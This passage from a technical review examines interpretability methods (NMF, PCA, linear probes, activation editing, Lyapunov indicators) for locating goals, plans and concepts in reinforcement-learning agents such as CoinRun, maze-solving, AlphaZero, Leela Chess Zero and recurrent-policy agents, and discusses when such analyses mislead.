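Even a perfect account of the value function would not reveal the agent's goal. The value function estimates how much reward the current policy will collect. On an ordinary level, a policy that just runs right and avoids hazards will end up at the coin, so when the coin comes into view, the reward is near and the correct value is high. The correct value would be just as high for a policy that chases the coin, so we should expect the coin to have positive attribution in either agent.

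The OpenAI analysis was meant to show which parts of the screen the network uses to predict success, and it correctly identified the coin as one of them on the levels examined. But a predictor of success is not necessarily the agent's goal.

The ambiguity is in the training data, so more careful analysis of ordinary levels would not remove it. Armstrong and colleagues demonstrated this with a proprietary algorithm that looks for different reward functions compatible with the same training data. After exploring some altered levels without receiving any reward, the algorithm produced one candidate that rewarded the coin and another that rewarded reaching the right. A person could then select the intended reward by choosing between two images. After further training on the coin candidate, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of altered levels.

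The value function also doesn't have to respond to the same things as the policy. Both teams trained their agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that uses the value function to help judge whether an action turned out better than expected, then makes the better actions more likely. After training, the value output has no further role, and deleting it wouldn't change the agent's actions. The value function and the policy do share inner layers, though, so they are likely to respond to many of the same things.

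The two seem to agree in this case, as the team tentatively concluded that both had come to favour the end of the level over the coin. But "reach the end" may not describe the policy exactly either. Koch and colleagues suspect that the agent learned this behaviour because moving as far right as possible is so simple. If every level ends in a solid wall, "keep moving right" can't be distinguished from "reach the wall", just as "get the coin" can't be distinguished from "reach the end" if the coin is always at the end.

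The OpenAI team removed the factors for buzzsaws and left-moving enemies, but did not report removing the one for coins. If the agent had still finished as many ordinary levels without the coin factor, that would have suggested it didn't need to see the coin. It would not have proved this, because the buzzsaw edit showed that the network can detect an object in more than one way.

A later study suggests that information about the coin may not reach the last layers of such a network. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a second policy to decide when a CoinRun agent should hand control to an expert on levels where the coin had been moved. When the second policy saw the screen, it called the expert 11.4% of the time with a coin present and never without one. When it saw only the activations of the agent's second-to-last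 layer, it called the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% of the time without one, and seemed to respond to ledges instead.

Trinh and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because the second policy might not have used information about the coin that was available but harder to use than the ledges. The result also concerns one late layer, while the OpenAI team found its coin factor in the third of five convolutional layers. A network could detect the coin early and discard that information before choosing an action. Training a probe for the coin on each layer would be a more direct test.

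### Locating a goal in a maze-solving network

Koch and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) searched more directly for goals in one of these agents. During its training, the cheese had always been in the top right 5 by 5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

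The researchers first studied the agent's behaviour in situations where the two goals conflict. In about 5,000 mazes, they identified the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model that used three distances between the cheese, the corner and the dividing square was right 82.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to go to nearby cheese, which suggests that it had more than one goal and that the layout of the maze influenced which one it pursued.

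Mini and colleagues then looked at a layer about halfway through the network, with 128 channels on a 16 by 16 grid. They found by eye, without NMF, that 11 channels were active at the position of the cheese. To test this, they replaced the activations of these channels with those from a different maze. This changed the most likely action at the dividing square in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. Both replacements disturb the network, but only the second changes the apparent position of the cheese, so the first serves as a control. The changes in 11% of mazes indicate that the channels also carry some other information.

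They could even redirect the agent by changing a single activation. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, they took the direct route to a target square and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of its t actions:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t).

In 13 by 13 mazes, editing one channel gave an average P of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese. Redirecting the agent to squares far from the route to the top right corner was also less successful.

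This is stronger evidence about a goal than the CoinRun edits provide. Making an agent blind to buzzsaws causes it to fail, but many other changes could also make it fail. If editing one number makes an agent walk competently to a place where there is no cheese, the agent must be using that number to choose its destination.

The experiments explain how the network tracks the cheese better than they explain how it chooses between the cheese and the corner. Mini and colleagues found channels for the cheese but none for the corner, the goal that training had produced by accident. They also computed a "top-right vector", the difference between the activations for a maze with an open path to the extreme corner and those for the original maze. Adding it made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the agent less likely to do so. Subtracting a similar "cheese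 vector" reduced cheese-seeking, mostly with the same effect as hiding the cheese.

### More recent searches for goals and plans

Later work has mostly also found a candidate representation and then tried to change behaviour with it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* examines an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Linear probes predicted the agent's later actions, such as the direction in which it would next push a box off a given square. They did far better with the agent's cell state than with the raw observation, which is evidence that the network had computed this information itself. The researchers then watched these predictions develop into connected routes, and edited them to make the agent form and carry out different plans.

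The choice of labels makes this approach useful for CoinRun. A probe for the coin's position can succeed whether or not the agent is going there. But to predict where the character will be in 50 steps on levels where the coin has been moved, a probe would have to distinguish heading for the coin from heading for the end of the level. A plan still isn't the same as a goal, since an agent can follow the same route for different reasons.

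The Heist agent, which collects keys in a fixed order, shows how easy it is to misread what a goal representation encodes. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* reports that strongly negative activations mark the areas that the agent still has to visit, and that they fade as it collects each object. Setting the activations in an area to zero made the agent avoid that area, even though the path was open. When the researchers swapped the objects around, the agent avoided the same area regardless of which object it contained, so the activations at least partly represented locations rather than keys. The researchers also warn that many of their other edits pushed activations well outside their normal range, and so may have redirected the agent through a mechanism that it doesn't normally use.

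Similar methods have had mixed results with language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to navigate a grid described in text. When the grid had a key but no door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of rollouts. Of its moves off the best route, 75% were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

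On 11 by 11 grids, a small nonlinear probe trained to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations identified 75.7% of the squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. PCA and NMF also look for linear directions, so they might well miss much of what the nonlinear probe recovered. The reconstructed grids helped explain the model's errors. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. An agent may therefore miss its target because it has the wrong picture of its surroundings, rather than because it is pursuing something else.

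The interventions were less successful. Arghal and colleagues pasted in activations from grids where the agent or the target was in a different place. Doing this in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had worked, did not change the model's choices. It had an effect only when they changed all the layers at once, and only at the text describing the grid or just before the model gave its move. They leave open whether the representations their probes found cause the model's behaviour.

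## How much of AlphaZero's chess network can NMF explain?

Researchers naming a CoinRun factor have to judge by eye what a patch of screen contains. In chess, they can check a factor's label exactly, because a short program can work out which squares a bishop attacks or whether a pawn is pinned. But chess is also a harder case, because the strongest programs, such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned the game by playing against itself, may rely on ideas that no human player has named.

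AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. The search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. McGrath and colleagues studied the network without the search. They applied NMF and linear probes for human chess concepts, and both methods explained the earlier part of the network better than the later part.

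### 720 maps of the board

The network has 20 blocks of layers. Each block outputs 256 channels on an 8 by 8 grid, with one grid position per square of the board, or 16,384 activations in all. If z is the output of one block, the next block computes

z′ = ReLU(z + g(z)),

where g consists of two convolutions. Each block therefore carries the earlier activations forward and adds to them, and the ReLU keeps the result non-negative, as NMF requires.

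McGrath and colleagues recorded the activations of each of the network's 20 blocks for 10,000 chess positions. Each block's matrix had one row per square of each position, giving 640,000 rows, and 256 columns. They fitted 36 factors to each matrix, or 720 in total. Each factor has 64 scores per position, one for each square, which they drew as a map over the board.

Some of the maps are easy to read. Two sets of factors mark the squares that the player's or the opponent's pieces can reach diagonally. In the first block, they cover only moves of up to three squares towards the upper right of the board, and later blocks extend this coverage. The development is gradual because each convolution combines a square only with its eight neighbours, so information about a bishop in one corner takes seven convolutions to reach the opposite corner.

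A factor in the third block counts how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square, which would help in calculating piece exchanges. Another factor seems to mark good moves, with high values on squares such as one where the opponent has left a queen undefended. This interpretation is less certain. Capturing an undefended queen is nearly always a good move, so a factor that only marks undefended pieces could produce a similar map.

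### Do activations stay on their squares?

Drawing the scores on a board assumes that the activations at the grid position for e4 describe e4 and its surroundings. The network's design encourages this but doesn't guarantee it. Every block has the same 8 by 8 shape and carries activations forward at the same position, but a block could still store information about e4 one position to the right, and a later convolution could move it back. The network would play just as well, but the board would show threats on the wrong squares.

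The alignment should be tightest at the two ends of the network. The input records each piece at its own square. The layers that output the move probabilities use only 1 by 1 convolutions, according to the 2022 version of McGrath and colleagues' study. These convolutions can't pass information between squares, so the network's scores for a bishop's moves must come from the activations at the bishop's square. The early maps highlight the squares that pieces can reach, but a late map may highlight the piece to be moved. Someone looking for destinations could find the late map unreadable even though it is perfectly aligned.

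A separate analysis provides a partial check. Using 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games, the researchers computed the covariance of each activation z with the presence of each type of piece on each square:

cov(z, x) = E[zx] − E[z]E[x],

where x is 1 if the piece is there and 0 if not. One channel at e4 covaried with opposing pawns in the centre throughout all 20 blocks. Another began with an opposing bishop in the centre and ended with a knight on c3, which attacks e4. Both stayed relevant to e4, but they are only two examples, and covariance can mislead. A first-block activation for pieces on d3, e3 and f3 also covaried with rooks in distant corners, apparently because that arrangement occurs mostly in openings, before the rooks have moved.

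Newer chess networks often use a transformer, whose attention layers pass information between any two parts of the input. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) give each square its own vector and argue that this makes activations directly attributable to squares. Activations are easy to look up by square, but attention can bring information to e4 from anywhere on the board in a single step, so even in this design the vector stored at e4 may describe other squares instead.

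### Why most of the later factors remained unexplained

McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the factors in the later blocks. They present selected examples and don't count how many of the 720 factors they could interpret, so the share that NMF explains is unknown. Labelling a random sample of factors from each block would give an estimate. Reconstruction error doesn't measure interpretability, because 36 factors could reproduce a block's activations closely without being meaningful to a chess player.

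The researchers suggest three possible reasons for the difficulty. One is that 36 is the wrong number of factors. The same number need not suit all 20 blocks. This would be the easiest explanation to test, by refitting the later blocks with, say, 18, 72 and 144 factors, but they don't report doing so.

Another possibility is that the activations no longer correspond to the same squares on the board. One could test this by moving a single piece and recording where the scores change. Every block carries activations forward at the same positions, so a shift of all the activations seems unlikely, but individual concepts could still move.

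The remaining possibility is that a late factor represents something too complex to understand without looking at earlier layers. Suppose a factor is active on a square when a capture there works because the defending piece is pinned. Its map would highlight one square in each position, and the positions would appear to have little in common. To interpret it, a person would need to know that it depends on one earlier factor for captures and another for pins.

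NMF's solution is not unique, which could add to the difficulty of interpreting the factors. The algorithm may have returned an unreadable set when a readable one would have fit the data equally well.

### What the probes found

The probes are evidence that the problem isn't just the number of factors. McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a chess position. They wrote 116 such functions themselves and took others from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. For each concept c, they trained probes on every block, at many stages of AlphaZero's training, by minimising

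mean of (w · z + b − c)² + λ‖w‖₁,

where z contains all 16,384 activations of the block and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty, whose strength is λ, pushes most weights to zero. For yes-or-no concepts, they passed w · z + b through a function that turns it into a probability.

By the tenth block, the probes explained over 75% of the variance in Stockfish's overall score for a position. Many concepts were much harder to predict from the raw input or an untrained network than from the trained one, so training had made this information easier to read. The NMF analysis reports no comparison with an untrained network.

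For most concepts, probe accuracy rose quickly through the early blocks and then levelled off or fell, typically after the tenth. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the later blocks either select moves or compute features outside their set of concepts. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) found a similar pattern in a transformer with 270 million parameters. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, compared with 50–65% in deeper layers. Since probes also do worse in later layers, refitting NMF with a different number of factors may not be enough to explain them. However, a concept that a linear probe can't detect may still be encoded nonlinearly.

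### What each method can miss

NMF treats each square separately, while a probe can combine information from the whole board. Material difference, the difference in total piece value between the two sides, is a sum over all 64 squares. A probe can compute that sum, but NMF has no factor for it unless the network has already collected the total at individual squares.

A probe needs separate weights for every square. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a channel that is active wherever the player can capture the opponent's queen. Players capture queens on some squares more often than others, so a sparse probe may keep weights only for the common squares and miss captures elsewhere. An NMF factor for the same channel would apply to every square.

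Probes also require someone to have thought of the concept, although their errors can be informative. The researchers examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score had the largest errors. In all 12 where it was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish handles such captures in its search, so its evaluation function can ignore them, while AlphaZero's activations apparently reflect them. NMF can't reveal differences through errors like these because its factors have no correct values to compare with.

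Neither method establishes what the network uses, and clean interventions are difficult in chess because changing one concept on the board can change another. If a queen shields its king from attack, for example, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check. McGrath and colleagues still say that a factor's interpretation is definitive only after quantitative validation, ideally by changing the input. For the factor that counts attackers, one could add an opposing knight that attacks an empty square and check that the score there rises by the expected amount, but they report no such test.

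### Concepts that grandmasters could learn

In a later study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev, McGrath and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and human players lack. They wanted a method that needed no human labels, could handle AlphaZero's mixture of binary and continuous inputs, and covered the search as well as the network. NMF on activations meets the first two requirements, so it is unsuitable mainly because it doesn't cover the search. It finds patterns that recur across separate positions, but a plan unfolds over several moves, and the interesting question is why AlphaZero prefers that plan to the alternatives.

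The researchers therefore compared the line of play that the search preferred with inferior lines that it had considered. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred and inferior lines, they looked for the vector v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

The inequality needs a margin, since otherwise v = 0 would satisfy it. The result is a sparse direction along which the preferred line scores higher throughout. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The search's preferences replace human labels, so a pattern that varies a lot but doesn't distinguish good plans from bad ones has no advantage.

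Most of the resulting directions were of little use. To filter them, Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This step eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

The next step used matrix factorisation to test whether each concept was novel. Schut and colleagues used singular value decomposition, the unconstrained factorisation behind PCA, to find one set of perpendicular directions that summarises the network's activations on AlphaZero's games and another for human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed it better than the human ones did, for every number of directions they used. This removed another 27.1% of concepts. In block 19, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and human games 7,857. The difference suggests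 that AlphaZero's games contain something extra, but these counts include dimensions along which the activations barely vary.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. All four improved, and together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts tested, stayed the same for three and worsened for two.

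This is encouraging but limited evidence that the grandmasters learned specific concepts. The researchers compared concept puzzles with randomly chosen positions when teaching the earlier version of AlphaZero, but they report no such control for the grandmasters, who may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. The study also didn't produce clear names for the concepts. For one concept, the researchers admit that it isn't obvious what two of its example positions have in common. Teaching by example doesn't require a name, but it leaves open whether the player has learned the concept that the vector represents.

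### Testing features against the rules of chess

Later work on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor to AlphaZero, comes closer to the validation that McGrath and colleagues asked for. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained simpler modules to reproduce each layer's computation with a few active features from a large set. They then wrote a rule for what a feature seemed to detect and measured precision (how often the rule held when the feature was active) and recall (how often the feature was active when the rule held).

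A feature that marks opposing pieces a pawn can capture had 97.0% precision and 86.6% recall. Tactical features did less well. One for checks that force the loss of a rook or queen had 71.5% precision and 11.6% recall, so its description was probably too broad. The published list is a selection, so these figures don't show what share of all features is readable.

Lin and colleagues also tested features by intervention. In one position, White could give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7, but the network gave the move a probability of only 28.8%. Removing White's pawn from g2 raised this to 91.7%, and leaving the pawn there but deleting the feature labelled as detecting it raised it to 90.6%. The two changes had nearly the same effect, which is good evidence that the label is right, at least in this position.

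They could also trace how earlier features affect later ones. When they made the network treat the h7 pawn as defended by a rook, a later feature for squares where the queen can give checkmate fell by 31.5%, and the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%. Readers trying to interpret AlphaZero's later NMF factors lacked this kind of link.

Some features in the late layers had simple meanings that a person looking only at the pieces would miss. One marked the destination of the network's top-ranked move with 99.2% precision, and another was active across the board when the network predicted a win. Some of AlphaZero's unexplained factors might also match the network's outputs, which researchers could check by comparing the factors' maps with its move probabilities. Even in Leela, some features remained unreadable. Lin and colleagues compared their features with single neurons but not with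 NMF factors, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the new decomposition rather than from better tests.

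## What does PCA show about agents with memory, and when does it mislead?

AlphaZero's network has no recurrent state, so the NMF analysis could treat its 10,000 chess positions as separate examples. In an agent with memory, each recurrent state depends on the previous one, and the sequence of states may matter more than any single state. Researchers usually plot this sequence with PCA. PCA can be applied directly to negative activations, unlike the NMF that OpenAI used on the memory of its Rubik's cube policy.

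### From a rollout to a curve

The plot places each time step at its scores on the first two components. PCA ignores the order of the time steps, but joining the points in time order shows the rollout as a curve.

Researchers usually interpret a tight cluster of points as a lasting mode of behaviour, and a loop as a repeating routine. A ring looks like a loop but contains states from many rollouts, and it suggests that the network represents something circular, such as a compass direction.

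Such shapes can also result from the projection, just as a spiral staircase looks like a circle from above. If an agent repeatedly walked the same route and kept a count of its laps in memory, its recurrent state might trace a spiral, but a plot of the first two components could show a closed loop and omit the count. Ruling this out requires checking whether the state returns to its starting point in all dimensions.

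### Recurrent policies that settle into loops

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, looked for loops in the recurrent states of a wide range of agents. Each agent plays several episodes in a row on the same maze or game level. After each episode it goes back to the start but keeps its recurrent state, so it can use what it found out on earlier attempts. If the state returns to the same value every episode, this is therefore not because it was reset.

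The team trained maze agents with evolution strategies, which test many slightly altered copies of a network and move the weights towards the better ones. The mazes are 10 by 10 grids with about 30% of the squares blocked, and the agent sees only the 3 by 3 block of squares around it. For games from the Procgen collection, including CoinRun, Heist and Jumper, the team also used PPO. The recurrent part of the network was a plain recurrent network, a gated recurrent unit (GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM) or Mamba, a more recent design.

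After a few episodes, the agents settled on a route, and PCA plots of their recurrent states formed closed loops. The loops appeared in mazes and in eight Procgen games, with all three architectures and both training methods. Their shapes differed between levels, but different architectures often produced similar shapes on the same level.

These loops also close in the full space, rather than drifting along a dimension that the PCA projection leaves out. The states at the start and end of a cycle were around 10⁻⁵ apart. However, this measurement was made by replaying a fixed sequence of observations and discarding runs that didn't close, so it shows that closed orbits exist but not how common they are.

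Li and colleagues then added random noise to the recurrent state at one time step. In the mazes and most of the games, the curve left the loop briefly and returned. In Bossfight and Bigfish, it sometimes stayed off the loop for much longer. Enemies and fish in these games move independently of the agent, so the observations don't repeat neatly from one episode to the next.

A plot is a poor way to judge this kind of recovery. The team computed the components from the undisturbed run, so a random disturbance to a 256-unit memory would have, on average, less than 1% of its squared length in the plotted plane. The curve could return to the loop while most of the disturbance remained in directions the plot doesn't show.

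### What the Lyapunov indicator adds

A finite-time Lyapunov indicator measures the recovery in all dimensions. One runs the agent twice, with a tiny difference between the two starting states, and records their separation δₖ after k steps. The indicator is the average logarithm of the growth per step:

λ = (1/K) [log(δ₁/δ₀) + log(δ₂/δ₁) + … + log(δ_K/δ_K₋₁)] = (1/K) log(δ_K/δ₀).

Li and colleagues divide by K − 1 instead of K, which makes no practical difference because their K is 1,000. Nearby states converge if λ is negative and separate exponentially if it is positive, as in a chaotic system. At λ = −0.01, a disturbance shrinks to about 0.005% of its original size over 1,000 steps.

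The team plotted the indicator for a GRU agent in mazes and for GRU and Mamba agents in Jumper. In all three cases, the values were mostly below zero for trained networks and above zero for randomly initialised ones. This is better evidence of stability than the PCA plots, because the indicator includes every unit and the result could easily have been the opposite. The indicator also measures what happens to nearby states, while a loop in a PCA plot shows only the path the state took.

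The comparison with random networks is not decisive, because the positive values depend partly on how the team initialised the networks. An untrained recurrent network also contracts if its initial weights are small enough.

Contraction also makes the loops less surprising. Suppose that, for a given input, each update multiplies the distance between any two states in some region by at most c < 1. If the agent repeats a route of T steps, it receives the same inputs every episode, so a full episode multiplies distances by at most cᵀ. Such a mapping has exactly one fixed point, so the state at the start of each episode converges to a single value, and the states in between form a closed loop. Li and colleagues prove this. A memory in which small differences fade will therefore form a loop whenever the agent's behaviour repeats, whatever the memory is for.

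The team argues that the loops are still more than a reflection of the repeated inputs, because the agent's own actions must produce those inputs. To test this, it started a trained network from 100,000 random states and replayed the observations from one successful route. Many of the states settled into "ghost orbits", the team's name for stable loops that produce the wrong actions. Only a few distinct groups of loops produced the actions needed to continue the route, and the team found such loops only in trained networks.

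The ghost orbits also show that a plot can mislead. Each is a closed, stable loop in a competent network, but the agent could not sustain it outside the replay. Interpreting a loop as a strategy therefore requires checking the agent's actions along it as well as its shape.

### Rings in a maze-solving agent

*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (Li and Liu, 2025), an earlier study with one of the same researchers, examined a GRU agent with 128 units in mazes of the same design. The agent reached the goal in 96% of 10,000 new mazes. Li and Liu replayed observations from good routes until the recurrent state settled, then applied PCA to the settled states. The states often formed a ring. Position around the ring matched the direction of travel, and distance from the centre sometimes matched distance to the goal.

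They caution that such rings are "two-dimensional abstractions" and don't establish that the rest of the space is organised the same way. They also turned each path into a 21 by 21 pixel image, brightest along the path and fading with distance, and applied PCA to the images. The images also formed a ring. Since the directions of the paths already form a circle, any system that responds smoothly to the path could produce a ring.

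To compare the two sets of data in more dimensions, Li and Liu used canonical correlation analysis. This method finds the pair of directions, one in the recurrent states and one in the path images, whose scores correlate most strongly, then finds further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The first ten correlations all exceeded 0.8. Baseline states, which were random but constrained to produce the same actions, matched the path images well for only about three pairs. The trained and random states were therefore hardest to tell apart in the few dimensions that a plot can show.

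That baseline is a weak comparison. As Li and colleagues describe it in their version of the experiment, it draws new noise at every time step and adjusts that noise to give the right action, so it has no memory of earlier observations. An untrained recurrent network given the same observations would retain some information about the route and might match the path images in more dimensions.

Li and colleagues also asked whether similar routes have similar loops. They measured the distances between path images and between the centres of the corresponding loops. The two sets of distances had a correlation of 0.95 for a maze agent, and 0.85 and 0.75 for two Jumper agents. The position of a loop therefore contains information about the route that someone would miss by looking at the shape of one loop at a time.

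The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that changed the agent's recurrent state. In a new maze, the agent typically needed about 250 steps to settle on a good route. When Li and Liu gave it the recurrent state from a run that had already settled, it needed about 50. It still needed about 50 when they randomised all but the dimensions that correlated most with the path images. When they randomised only those dimensions, it needed about 250 again, so the agent evidently uses the information in them. However, these dimensions came from the canonical correlation analysis, so the experiment doesn't test the ring that PCA found. Li and colleagues report the same experiment with matching figures, but it isn't an independent replication because the two papers share an author and a maze design.

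Li and Liu also measured Lyapunov exponents. The most common value was about −0.004 for the trained network and +0.028 for a random one. At −0.004 per step, a disturbance takes about 170 steps to halve, long enough for several trips through a 10 by 10 maze. They write that mature cycles often have values between −0.1 and −0.4, which would halve a disturbance in two to seven steps. The negative exponents support the claim that the loops attract nearby states, but the typical attraction in their histogram is weak.

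### A robot policy with 29 leading components

PCA can also describe where an agent's states normally lie, which might help correct the agent. Lee (2026) tried this with simulated robot arms in *Diffeomorphic Hidden-State Steering*. The policies are Transformers trained to imitate demonstrations. They read the last ten observations together, so they have no recurrent state, but each summarises these observations in a vector of 512 activations, which Lee calls the hidden state.

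For a task called Square, Lee replayed the training demonstrations through the policy and recorded about 27,000 of these vectors. The first 29 components explained 90% of the variance. Lee then divided the vectors into eight clusters and applied PCA to each. The 29-dimensional subspaces of different clusters were at an average angle of 44.7° to each other. This suggests that the data follow a curved surface, because if they lay in a flat 29-dimensional subspace, the clusters should share most of their leading directions.

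The angle needs a baseline because it weights all 29 directions equally, and the last few in each cluster may contain so little variance that chance largely determines them. Dividing the same vectors into eight groups at random would show how large an angle arises without any curvature, but Lee doesn't report this comparison.

The steering method uses an invertible nonlinear map Φ to convert a hidden state h into 512 new coordinates z = Φ(h), whose directions can vary from place to place. It then shrinks each coordinate according to its variance aᵢ in the demonstrations,

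zᵢ → aᵢ / (aᵢ + β) × zᵢ,

and maps the result back. Coordinates that vary a lot in the demonstrations barely change, and those that hardly vary move close to zero. The constant β sets the strength. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes when Lee added noise to the observations:

| Task | Unmodified policy | Only leading PCA components kept | Nonlinear steering | Actions smoothed over time |
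|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 39.7% | 21.7% | 51.7% | 57.7% |
| Transport | 37.3% | 22.0% | 41.0% | 56.3% |
| Can | 55.3% | 16.3% | 61.7% | 57.3% |
| Coffee-D1 | 67.0% | 24.3% | 73.0% | 61.3% |

Steering raised success by 3.7 to 12 percentage points. Simply smoothing the actions did better than steering on two of the four tasks, and combining the two methods did better still on those tasks. Without noise, however, steering lowered success on Transport from 45% to 36%.

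Keeping only the 29 leading PCA components for Square reduced success even without noise, from 79.0% to 66.7%, so the policy depends on information in the remaining 10% of the variance. Keeping 29 of the nonlinear coordinates gave 80.0%. When Lee kept all 512 PCA components and shrank them by the same rule as in the steering method, success under noise was 44.0%, compared with 50.3% for nonlinear steering in a matched test. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 0 to 12.7 points, so the advantage of nonlinear coordinates is uncertain when no components are discarded.

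The leading components do matter to the policy, though. Observation noise disturbs the hidden state, and Lee applied only part of that disturbance at every step. Success on Square was 30.7 points higher with the part in the low-variance PCA components than with the part in the leading ones. Lee didn't rescale the two parts, so they may have differed in size, and the result doesn't establish that the policy is more sensitive to the leading components per unit of disturbance.

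### Structure that was there before training

These shapes are not evidence of learning if an untrained network produces them too. In *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, the robot policy with random weights produced them when it received compressed codes of camera images, and the order persisted under four schemes for choosing the random weights.

A layer of random weights tends to keep similar inputs close together, so a plot of its output partly reproduces the arrangement of its input. The study used networks without memory and judged the plots by eye. A recurrent network's state can also look ordered because its inputs usually change gradually during a rollout and the state will tend to follow them.

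Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, include an untrained reference. They trained simulated fruit flies to explore without external reward and compared the agents' memories with recordings from the brains of real flies. In the real flies, the difference in activity between the two sides of one brain region correlates with turning, and the sum correlates with forward speed. An artificial network has no left and right sides, so the researchers searched the principal components of its LSTM for two that behaved in the same way.

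For the agent that best matched the flies, the difference between the chosen components correlated with turning at 0.153, and their sum correlated with forward speed at 0.413. The figures for the real flies were 0.191 and 0.429. A search over many pairs of components can find a fairly good match by chance, so these figures mean little without a baseline. The best pair in a randomly initialised network reached only 0.021 and 0.113.

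This supports the claim that training created the pattern, but the pattern is faint. A correlation of 0.153 accounts for about 2% of the variation in turning. Kutscher and colleagues also trained each type of agent only once, so the result might differ with another random start. The untrained network controlled its own simulated fly, which moved differently and therefore supplied different inputs, and this could explain some of the gap.

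### Smooth curves from random walks

PCA can produce smooth, simple curves even from data with no structure beyond the fact that each point lies near the last. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, work out the mathematics. A random walk starts at zero and adds an independent random step each time:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ.

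Suppose that the steps average to zero and have a squared length of about 1, and that the space has far more dimensions than the walk has steps. Random directions in such a space are almost perpendicular, so different steps have inner products close to zero. Two positions xₛ and xₜ have their first min(s, t) steps in common, which gives

xₛ · xₜ ≈ min(s, t).

These inner products, once centred, determine the PCA scores: each component's scores over time form an eigenvector of the table of inner products. The table min(s, t) has a simple inverse, with 2 along the diagonal and −1 on either side, apart from one corner. Multiplying a sequence u by this inverse gives

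−uₜ₋₁ + 2uₜ − uₜ₊₁.

A cosine keeps its shape under this operation. If uₜ = cos(πkt/n), where n is the number of steps, the result is 2[1 − cos(πk/n)] uₜ. The ends of the sequence don't quite fit, but their effect vanishes for long walks. The eigenvalues of the original table are the reciprocals,

λₖ = 1 / (2[1 − cos(πk/n)]) ≈ n² / (π²k²).

Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, component k explains the share

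6 / (π²k²)

of the variance. That is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third, however long the walk is. The first 12 components explain 95%. A researcher who found these shares in an agent's memory might conclude that it tracks a handful of quantities, although the walk moves in a new direction at every step.

The scores are cosine waves. The first completes half a wave over the course of the walk, the second a full wave and the third one and a half. Plotting the second against the first gives a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, and plotting the third against the second gives a curve that crosses itself to form a loop. In a simulated walk of 1,000 steps, the curves matched this prediction almost exactly in 10,000 dimensions and were still recognisable in 1,000.

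The same calculation works for a closed walk, which is random except that it ends where it began. Each wave must then also end at the value where it began, so the waves come in pairs, a sine and a cosine with the same number of complete cycles and equal eigenvalues. The first pair explains 61% of the variance, and plotting the sine against the cosine gives a circle. If an agent's recurrent state returned to its starting point by an otherwise random route, the PCA plot would therefore show a smooth, round loop.

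Li and colleagues treat the smoothness and lack of self-crossings of the loops in recurrent policies as signs that the recurrent state moves within a few dimensions. This is weak evidence, because a closed random walk in hundreds of dimensions would have the same features. The measurements of closure and contraction are still valid because they don't depend on the plots.

Recurrent states differ from a random walk in one important respect, which is that they usually forget. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analyse a walk that loses a fraction α of its position at each step:

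xₜ = (1 − α)xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ.

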